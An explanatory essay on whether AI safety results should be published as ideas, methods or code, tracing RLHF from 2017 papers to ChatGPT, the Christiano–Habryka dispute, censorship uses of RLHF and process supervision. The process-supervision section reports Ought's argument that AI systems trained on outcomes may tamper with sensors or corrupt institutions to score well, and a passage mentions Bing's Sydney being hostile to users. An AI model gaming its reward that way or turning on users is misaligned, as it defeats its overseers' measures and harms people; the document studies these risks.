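# Publishing Safety Research as Ideas or as Working Code to Control Who Can Use It

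## What it means to publish a result as an idea, a method or working code

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Safety results often help people with other aims too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a discovery about how a network works inside may suggest how to build a stronger one. Anyone who worries that AI capabilities, meaning what the systems can do, are growing too fast therefore has reason to care who uses a safety result and how soon.

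A researcher can publish a safety result as a prose argument, a theorem, a description of a method or a working program. Some researchers hope that the more abstract forms will give their safety colleagues the idea they need, while a company in a hurry will have to wait for code it can run. But the company may have more engineers and be able to turn a description into a program faster than those colleagues can.

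### From a bare claim to trained weights

A publication's level of formalization is how close it comes to working code. Best-of-n sampling, for example, can be published as a one-sentence description or as a working program. A language model answers the same question several times, a second program scores the answers, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is a safety technique when the scorer rates harmlessness, but replacing only the scorer with one that rates the correctness of mathematical solutions makes the model better at mathematics.

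| Level | What the publication contains | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | "We cut harmful answers sharply without retraining the model" | Everything except the knowledge that it works |
| Concept | Draw several answers, score them, keep the best | The scorer, the number of answers, the program |
| Mathematical statement | A formula for how highly the winner is likely to rank | The scorer and the program |
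| Pseudocode | The loop, step by step, in no particular programming language | The scorer and the settings |
| Full method | How the scorer learned from human judgements, which settings worked, what failed | The programming, the judgements and the computing time |
| Code | The program itself | The judgements and the computing time |
| Data and weights | The judgements, and the numbers the scorer's network learned from them | A machine to run it on |

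Others have drawn up similar lists. The list in Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019) ranges from a concept to a fully runnable system, and the paper treats the timing of a release and its audience as separate choices. Shevlane and Dafoe's list in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) ranges from basic insights to easy-to-use tools.

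The order is only rough. A group can release weights and keep its training code, and a theorem may be less useful in practice than the plain concept one row above it. Part of the trouble is that people use "formal" to mean both precise and runnable. For example, suppose the model draws its n answers independently. The chance that the winner is in the top fraction q of the answers the model could give, as the scorer ranks them, is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, because the winner misses the top fraction only if all n answers miss it. For sixteen answers and the top tenth, the chance is about 81%. The result is exact, but nobody can run it, and it gives no reason to trust the scorer.

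A dozen lines of script, by contrast, improve the answers as soon as someone runs them. But the script doesn't show why the answers may get worse again when n grows very large, as the selected answer is increasingly the one that benefits most from the scorer's mistakes. The script is useful to people who need the technique working quickly, including many safety researchers, but deciding when to rely on it is easier with the theorem and the explanation.

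### Which parts researchers think they must share

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers how openly they should share each part of their work. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, they contacted 3,030 people with papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 completed at least some of the survey. Each respondent judged three aspects of research drawn at random from seven, so only 143 to 174 people judged any one aspect. Among those asked about each aspect, 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

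On a scale where 5 means "must be shared every time" and 3 means that researchers are encouraged to share, the high-level description scored an average of 4.81, the results 4.63, the detailed description 4.52 and the algorithm 4.30. Code averaged 3.74, training data 3.54 and the trained model 3.46. The largest drop is between the algorithm and the code that implements it. By these standards, researchers can keep their code private if they fully explain their method, but publishing a claim without that explanation is well outside the field's norms.

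The survey dates from 2019, when OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages out of concern about misuse. Respondents were also more likely to be academics than non-respondents were. Although the researchers surveyed favoured openness, 59% agreed that institutions should hold serious discussions before publishing work with some chance of adverse effects.

### Know-how that a description leaves out

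Even a fully described method can fail to transfer. One reason is tacit knowledge, which the sociologist Harry Collins defined in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Scientists conceal some of this knowledge or have no room to print it. In other cases, the writer and reader attend to different variables, or something is easy to show but hard to describe. Experimenters also do things that matter without noticing, and people use some skills, such as speaking their native language correctly, without knowing how.

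His first case was the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that several laboratories were trying to copy around 1970. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals contained very good information on how to build one, yet everybody who worked from the articles alone failed. The circuit diagram did not show that the wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Builders naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

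For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire. The quality factor of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. A team in Glasgow then passed 100 million, after a Moscow physicist had twice spent a week working in their laboratory. He taught them to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to accept a poorer vacuum in trial runs. They said they had mostly learned patience from him, because he would make tiny changes to the set-up for days before he believed a figure.

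Both stories suggest that prose slows readers down, but even a bare claim that something works gives them useful information, provided they believe it. A physicist who built helium-neon lasers told Collins that the work took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing that the laser could fire: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Some Western scientists had doubted the Moscow figures. The Glasgow team became convinced after a few days in Moscow, although they saw no high measurement there, and that conviction kept them going through months of failure.

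Know-how is easier to pass on in software than in the sapphire case. Collins lists "turnkey" packaging among the ways a craft becomes routine, and a program that runs unchanged on someone else's machine comes close to that. The code already includes any detail like the short wire, whether or not its author knew that it mattered. Withholding the code makes tacit knowledge important again, which most hurts the readers who have the least of it. These may well be students and small safety groups, rather than a company whose staff have trained many similar models.

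### Dangerous ideas and dangerous details

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the standard terms for discussing the risks of publication. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and demonstrating that the bomb is possible makes others more likely to try. Bostrom also describes the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea that is already public raises the risk. Clumsy suppression can have this effect, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the idea is worth having.

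Withholding code and weights reduces data hazards but not idea hazards. How much protection this gives depends on whom the researcher wants to slow down. Ovadya and Whittlestone add product hazards, meaning software that people can use for harm without modifying it, and match the hazards to types of adversary. Finished products help people with almost no technical skill, while models, data and code help those who have some skill but lack access to high-quality researchers.

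Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A strong insight most helps capable groups that were close to reaching it. Code is more useful to less skilled groups, because highly skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help groups that cannot afford to train the model themselves.

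Their reasoning is about deliberate misuse, and a laboratory racing to build better models is a different kind of reader. But if the reasoning also applies to such laboratories, publishing an idea without its code would be a poor way to control who can use it. The best-staffed AI companies could work from the idea alone, while a small safety group would be left without the code it needed.

Publishing a result in abstract form does still slow start-ups and hobbyists, and many of the people who would build on it work outside leading companies. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that someone who sees the use of a new technique may have to convince a superior that it justifies the cost, and a working demonstration makes that easier. Without one, a company could have every skill needed to use an abstract result and never do so.

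### Dual use as a ratio

A capability externality is a speed-up in AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways it can arise. First, alignment work can make existing systems more useful, which brings in money and gives developers better tools for building the next system. Second, it can produce insights into how to build stronger models. Third, researchers can spend safety funding on capabilities. Fourth, talk of how dangerous AI might become can persuade people that it is worth building. The form of publication mainly affects the second, and to some extent the first. Keeping code private doesn't prevent safety funding from being spent on capabilities, and talk of danger can persuade people even if no code is released.

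The size of the effect is disputed. Guest and colleagues suspect that incidental insights matter little at the margin, because so many people already work on capabilities on purpose. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a forum post, counters that robustness, the ability of a model to cope with unusual inputs, accounted for only about 50 deep-learning papers at ICML in 2022, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that year's work. Most of those papers address present-day products, and the post guesses that effectively about ten people do work relevant to much more powerful systems. That last estimate is rough, but the argument holds even if it is fairly far off.

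Almost any practical alignment technique will have some externality, so nearly all of them are "dual use". *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues for comparing how much a technique accelerates AI with how much it improves the chance of a good outcome. The post's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly and is the best-known technique to have served both alignment and capabilities. On this view, the complaint against RLHF is that it helps more with the alignment that products need than with the alignment that would keep a superintelligence from killing everyone.

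The form of publication can change either side of the ratio of safety adoption to capability uptake. If withholding code cuts capability uptake by a quarter but safety adoption by three quarters, the ratio gets worse, even though both have fallen.

A ratio also treats all progress as the same kind. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* models research as a technology tree, like those in strategy games, where each discovery unlocks others. Some branches lead to safe superintelligent AI and others to an unsafe version. The players include pure researchers, firms seeking profit and people who will build whichever version becomes possible first. A result is good if unlocking it makes the safe version more likely to arrive first, given what the other players are doing. A result's importance therefore depends mainly on what it leads to, so making existing products 5%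 better matters less than creating a new ability.

The same post grants that work on more abstract questions, such as what it would mean for an AI to share human values, is less useful to other people. This point about abstract subjects lends little support to describing a practical technique in abstract terms, because the technique is still just as useful to anyone who can reconstruct it.

### Counting the months

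A simple account of delay brings most of this together. Abstraction postpones capability uptake by some number of months and safety adoption by some other number. Independent rediscovery, in which someone reaches the result without the publication, puts a ceiling on the first delay, because after that point withholding the details no longer holds anyone back. The delay gained is therefore

min(time from prose, time to rediscovery) − min(time from code, time to rediscovery).

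Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability users need 1 month to put a technique to work from code and 6 months from prose alone, but would find it on their own in 4. Publishing only prose then delays them by 3 months, not 5. Safety researchers, who have fewer engineers, need 2 months with code and 12 with prose, a delay of 10 months. Withholding the code is worthwhile only if a month of delay in capability uptake is worth more than three months of delay in safety adoption. That could be true if the technique opened up a dangerous line of development. It seems unlikely for an ordinary technique, because delaying one method by three months delays AI as a whole by much less.

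The conclusion reverses if the safety researchers who matter are theorists who never meant to run anything. They might take 3 months instead of 2, so achieving the same 3 months of delay would slow them by only one month. The result depends on who the readers are.

The time to rediscovery also depends on whose rediscovery counts. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a publication does less harm if would-be misusers could have made the discovery themselves, but they reject the argument that another research group would soon have published it anyway. If every group reasoned that way, none would hold back, so a researcher should ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. In the example, suppose the 4 months were only a forecast of when another university would release the result, and a common rule would have stopped that university from publishing too. The gain would then no longer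 be capped at 4 months and would rise to 5, which is still half the loss.

Rediscovery may not help safety researchers at all. If a company finds the technique and keeps it to itself, the researchers still wait the full 12 months.

A researcher has a reason to publish only prose at first, because she can add the code later but cannot take it back. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, and they argue that slowing it can give people time to build defences. But the benefit of waiting shrinks quickly if *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* is right that hoarded secrets lose their value fast.

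### Giving different readers different amounts

With tiered access, the publisher tries to avoid this trade-off by checking who is asking and giving some readers more detail than others. In the invented example, safety researchers would receive the code and have the technique working in 2 months, while everyone else would work from the written description. One version in Ovadya and Whittlestone is modelled on biology laboratories, which follow stricter procedures for more dangerous microbes. People and organisations would apply to be recognised as safe, undergo an audit, and then receive all the material at their level. In looser versions, researchers approve requests one at a time or share a repository within a group they trust.

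Guest and colleagues similarly suggest that when alignment findings could also speed up capabilities, researchers share them only with people who are building safeguards. They concede that this goes against scientific norms of openness and makes findings harder to check and build on, and they conclude that it will often be the wrong choice. It also requires telling people who build safeguards apart from people who advance capabilities, which is awkward when the same company employs both. Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote in 2019 that researchers who received a request for a sensitive model often just looked the person up on Google.

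## How reinforcement learning from human feedback went from blog posts to ChatGPT

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and published the full method in June 2017. OpenAI released working code that August. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and people in AI safety began to argue about whether the research had mainly helped their work or mainly sped up the race to build stronger systems. This history is a good test of whether the form of a publication decides who uses it, because any company that only needed code had it five years before ChatGPT.

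### Comparisons, a reward model and an optimiser

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but could not write a rule for it. Like best-of-n sampling, it relies on a scorer trained on human judgements. But RLHF changes the model itself so that its first answer is likely to score well, which removes the need to generate many answers and pick the best.

The process starts when a model writes two or more answers to a prompt and a paid rater picks the best. Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people struggle to score consistently on an absolute scale, as shown in early trials reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019).

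The researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer and produces a single number, r. Suppose a rater preferred answer a to answer b. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for text, the predicted probability of that choice depends only on the gap between the two scores:

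P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average, over all the comparisons, of

loss = −log P(a preferred to b).

If the two answers score the same, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If a leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If b leads by 2 points, the reward model has the order wrong and the loss is 2.13. Wrong predictions therefore dominate the training. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

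Finally, the original model practises against the reward model. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually one called PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, the model would drift towards whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, an idea they took from earlier work on dialogue and music:

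R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here π is the probability the model now gives answer y, ρ is the probability it gave y before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become twenty times more likely loses about 3β in reward. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that raters compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

### A blog post, a paper and a thousand lines of Python

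In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, dates his first blog post on the subject to 2015. He wanted people to rate an AI's actions by their likely consequences, and developers to train the AI to choose highly rated actions. As he remembers it, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 dismissed the idea because human judgements are expensive. The idea was public, but few researchers took it up, and changing that required a demonstration that it was affordable rather than another blog post.

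The idea also predated safety researchers' interest in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and says its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier papers dealt with small problems and hand-coded features. The 2017 team used deep networks and applied the approach to Atari games and simulated robots.

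The team's contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks, and the contractors judged less than 1% of what the AI did in training. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, though the team had no obvious formula for scoring one.

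The paper ranks as a full method on the scale from bare claim to trained weights. It includes the adjustments that made the system work, such as averaging several reward models and assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. The team also asked raters about the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, and reported that this hurt performance on some tasks, which anyone copying the method would otherwise have had to discover themselves.

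Nobody involved was trying to slow the spread of the method. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote on DeepMind's behalf that safety research had to be open and collaborative for good practice to spread widely. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the algorithm as a step towards safe AI. The code, RL-Teacher, contained a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page where people could give feedback. Excluding the agents, it was under 1,000 lines of Python. OpenAI itself advertised the wider use in *Gathering human feedback*, pointing out that the technique would also help wherever a reward is hard to specify.

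Some outsiders built on this work. SourcePulse's *learning-from-human-preferences by mrahtz* describes a reimplementation that used OpenAI's public code for the reinforcement-learning algorithm and learned to play Pong and the driving game Enduro. By late 2021, academics had *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods. But these people were training game players and robots, and RL-Teacher was of little use to a company that wanted to sell generated text.

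### Language models and the trouble with raters

Christiano had wanted to apply RLHF to language almost from the start. A trial in 2017 used LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformers behind today's language models, and the results were too weak to justify a larger attempt. The version that worked came well over a year later than he had planned, and by then OpenAI had GPT-2.

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, it continued stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The results for summaries were worse. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip the preamble. The raters' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters apparently used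 copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

The team released its training code, but only for the simpler set-up in which raters finish all their comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. The code ran only on a model about a sixth the size of the original. The team also released tuned copies of that smaller model and some of the human labels.

Böhm and co-workers also trained a summariser that year, using reinforcement learning and a reward learned from human ratings. This is some evidence that RLHF for language would have appeared without OpenAI's safety team, but it is not very strong because the 2017 paper had been public for two years.

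Stiennon and colleagues fixed the summaries in 2020, and many of their changes were to how they worked with raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave each rater regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The paper describes this work with raters, which a code release would not show.

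OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, beat the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate such summaries, did so in 43%. OpenAI published 64,832 of the comparisons along with code for running the finished 1.3-billion-parameter models.

### From a research project to a product

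In January 2021, OpenAI gave customers an early InstructGPT model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It had learned only from example answers written by people. A year later, OpenAI made newer InstructGPT models the default for its customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first time the company's alignment research had gone into its product.

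The paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), followed in March. The team hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reinforcement-learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

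From this they concluded that spending more on alignment was, at the time, a cheaper way to please customers than training larger models. Their safety paper thus made a commercial argument for using a safety technique. Whether RLHF counts as an advance in capabilities depends on what "capabilities" means. OpenAI thought the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that people had struggled to bring out with prompts.

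The paper also included details that a short description would omit. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and nine answers give 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computing time.

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on 30 November in a post that covers the training in a few paragraphs. The company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. It started with a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series, trained it on conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts, and then applied RLHF. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free in a chat window.

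| Date | What appeared | What an outsider could run |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blog post | Nothing |
| June 2017 | Full method for games and simulated robots | Nothing |
| August 2017 | RL-Teacher | The whole process, for games and simulated robots |
| September 2019 | Full method for GPT-2 | Training code for a small model |
| September 2020 | Full method for summaries | Finished models, with the comparisons as data |
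| January to March 2022 | InstructGPT and its paper | OpenAI's own models, as a customer |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT and a short description | A free chat window |

After 2017, OpenAI steadily moved RLHF closer to a product while releasing less and less that outsiders could train themselves. By the time RLHF was worth a lot of money, outsiders were working mainly from written descriptions. OpenAI didn't present the shrinking releases as a safety measure.

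OpenAI, whose safety team had developed RLHF, was also the first company to turn it into a successful product. Publishing the research more abstractly could not have prevented that, because the people building the product didn't need the publication. Christiano himself co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

It is much harder to say which step brought in other companies. The code had been available since 2017, but models worth tuning and a product that made the benefit obvious came later. ChatGPT combined a large model, dialogue data, a free interface and RLHF, so people can still disagree about what RLHF contributed.

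### What Christiano and Habryka disagreed about

Christiano defended his work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that RLHF had so far made little difference to companies' revenue, since they could get most of the benefit by training models to imitate good examples. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, someone would have built it whatever safety researchers did. In a footnote added later, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early work on language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

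But he also thought safety research needed a working version of the basic method. Without one, people could only speculate about how it would fail, and sceptics could fairly ask why anybody should worry about exotic failures of a technique nobody had tried. More ambitious proposals need the same parts. For example, debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, also requires training a model on scarce human verdicts.

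He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained useful time. If models had stayed awkward to use, the public would have kept underrating them, and progress would have been more sudden once people realized what the models could do.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about revenue. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by pushing Google and Microsoft to compete with each other. He also did not think somebody else would have done it soon. He said Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and he did not count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

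That exception fits what Collins found with lasers and sapphire. The one rival Habryka could name had hired former OpenAI employees, so it did not have to start from the papers.

Christiano answered that the gains from RLHF itself were modest. He said ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for ordinary users, was easy to access, and came out when people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate well-written conversations, would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have realized what the models could do by the time of GPT-4 at the latest. He added that John Schulman, who led the ChatGPT team, would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway.

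Habryka was not persuaded. He thought that good dialogues would have been much harder to collect and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said, and that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also pointed out that Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had warned him that it removed a commercial bottleneck.

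Habryka and Christiano ended up closer on the size of the effect than they had begun. Habryka counted $200 billion to $500 billion a year as investment in AI, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total that large. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time to AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI and feared a race between large companies.

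Those figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano was right that good dialogues would have done nearly as well, its share is close to zero. The two therefore disagreed more about RLHF's impact than about ChatGPT's, because they differed on how good the alternative was.

### What evidence could settle it

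Some experiments bear on this, but none fairly tested imitation of good dialogues. In the 2020 summarization experiment, a model trained by imitation scored 43%, against 61% for a much smaller model trained with RLHF. But the imitation model had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users wrote under their own posts, while Christiano was talking about good examples. RLHF also led to longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

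The InstructGPT paper comes closer to a fair test of RLHF against demonstrations alone. Its full-sized RLHF model won about 73% of comparisons against the same GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations. That is a clear win, but the RLHF model was also trained using rankings on some 33,000 prompts, in addition to demonstrations on about 13,000. The test does not show what the same people would have achieved by spending all their time on better demonstrations.

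However, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (April 2022) got better results than InstructGPT on summarization with ordinary supervised training. People wrote comments on 100 summaries, a model used the comments to write better versions, and the final model was trained on such improved summaries. Judges preferred its summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT. This was one narrow task, and it compared a specialized model with a general-purpose one, so it shows only that supervised training can do better when the examples are good enough.

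Users who had worked with two of OpenAI's models for developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, disagreed about whether the second was much better. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained with reinforcement learning, but the two may also have differed in other ways. According to commenters who had read OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 had been trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. If so, both models depended on human ratings, and the comparison is between two ways of using them.

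Habryka saw some additional evidence in Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Sydney was hostile to some of its users, and Habryka called it "economically unviable". A reply attributed the hostility to poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka granted that bad data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

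The exchange did expose a weakness in the other evidence. Most of the experiments measure the quality of typical answers, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people cares more about the worst ones. RLHF could matter a great deal to the decision to launch even if it does little for typical answers, in which case both men would be partly right.

A decisive test would train two copies of one base model, using the same number of hours of skilled human work on each. One copy would learn only from human-written dialogues, while the other would also go through RLHF. The developer would then release both through the same chat interface, let the public try to break them, and count how many users came back and how many conversations ended badly.

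The claim that somebody else would have built it needs different evidence, namely when companies with no former OpenAI staff began their own RLHF projects. Only projects begun before 30 November 2022 would support Christiano's case, because ChatGPT's release that day made it widely known that RLHF worked.

Who was right matters little to the question of publication. If Christiano was, RLHF hardly sped up AI, and no form of publication could have changed much. If Habryka was, the damage came from a product launched by a company that already had the method and the people. The 2017 code looks unimportant in either case. The detailed InstructGPT paper may have mattered more, since any rival that wanted to catch up after ChatGPT could use it.

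It is also unclear how much safety researchers gained from having RLHF early. OpenAI used it on problems where a person can't easily check the answer, such as summarising whole books. But Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly with GPT-3. To show results, debate and the related idea of splitting a task into parts that people can check needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He found this the most convincing argument against the impact of his work, because the researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something else.

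### RLHF in 2026 and its use by censors

RLHF is still a standard part of training language models. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) call it a predominant framework for turning a raw model into an assistant. Developers optimise the language model against the reward model with PPO or a newer variant.

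Developers now rely less on human feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and model-generated preferences replace many human comparisons. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Other developers reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of the whole answer.

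Ball and Hackemann worry mainly about a different kind of unintended user. Alignment makes a model follow somebody's intentions, whether or not those intentions are good. A company that chooses its raters for their political views, or tells them which opinions to prefer, can use RLHF to build a model that promotes those views and declines to discuss others. Written principles make this easier, because the company can then change the model's politics by editing a document instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

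In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim that this was the right group. They also noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse certain instructions.

The best evidence of misuse comes from China. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the country's internet regulator makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Developers must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

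This shows a government using the refusal side of alignment for political ends, but not how much the published research helped. Chinese developers also remove forbidden material from the training data, and some chatbots appear to delete an answer after writing it, neither of which requires RLHF. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban a model it dislikes. They also describe the changes made by training as fairly shallow, since users can often bypass them. Unlike a ban, RLHF leaves a censor with a model that is still useful on every other subject.

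Withholding code would do little about this. Ball and Hackemann worry about use by governments and the largest AI companies, which have the staff to work from a written description. They also don't want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards hurt people too. They want companies to be more open about how they apply the methods and to release their alignment policies and training data, at least to independent auditors. For companies that refuse, or that answer to a government that is doing the censoring, they want standard tests that outsiders can run on a finished model to find out what it suppresses.

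## Process supervision and the training of reasoning models

Process supervision rewards a model for each step of its reasoning, whereas RLHF usually rewards it for the finished answer. Safety researchers argued for process supervision in 2022, and in 2023 OpenAI published a successful version along with 800,000 human judgements. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in 2024. The best-documented one did not use process supervision, although the timing makes the method look like a clear case of companies turning safety research into a capability.

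### Marking the answer or marking the steps

Outcome supervision, the alternative, rewards only the final result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example in which the two disagree. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One of their models reasoned like this:

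| The model's solution, shortened | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Three outings with two masks each make 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

Outcome supervision treats every step as correct because the answer, 12, is right. But Uesato and colleagues told their human markers to count nothing after the first serious mistake as correct. If a model instead gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong, outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong, while process supervision gives credit for the first nine.

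### Ought's essay and DeepMind's experiment

Ought, a research organisation interested in using AI for literature reviews, made the safety argument for process supervision in *The spectrum*, an April 2022 essay with no mathematics or code. Ought argued that any measure of outcomes is only a stand-in for what people want, and that as AI systems improve, they will find ways to score well without doing what people want. If the easiest way to score well is to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution, they will eventually do so. When people understand and approve each step, they have grounds to trust the result before seeing how it turns out. Ought compared this to engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope, which came from understanding its parts and the plan for deploying them.

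Ought also favored process supervision for a reason it called differential capabilities. Outcomes are easy to measure when an AI is trying to keep people watching videos or persuade them in a short conversation, but they are expensive or impossible to measure for thirty-year forecasts, AI policy or alignment research. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, AI may become very persuasive long before it can help with policy.

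So Ought wanted AI companies to take up the idea. It expected them to drift towards supervising outcomes, as researchers in computer vision and language had already done, and hoped that impressive results from process supervision would change their habits. Publishing the idea as an essay was a handicap because an essay could not provide those results.

Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind had discussed the argument with Ought and commented on a draft of the essay. Seven months after the essay appeared, he and his colleagues published the first comprehensive experimental comparison. Because Uesato already knew the argument before the essay came out, that interval is a poor guide to how long researchers new to it would have needed.

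The study used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters. The outcome-based version learned from its own solutions when they reached the right final answer, while the process-based version learned to imitate complete human solutions. Their error rates on final answers were almost the same, at 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based model. But among the problems with right answers, 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the process-based model.

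The team then added reward models to score solutions. Annotators marked the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. One reward model learned from these labels and another only from whether final answers were right. Oddly, the one trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The team suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. Their best system combined this reward model with imitation of human solutions. It got 12.7% of final answers wrong, and 3.4% of its solutions with correct final answers had a faulty step.

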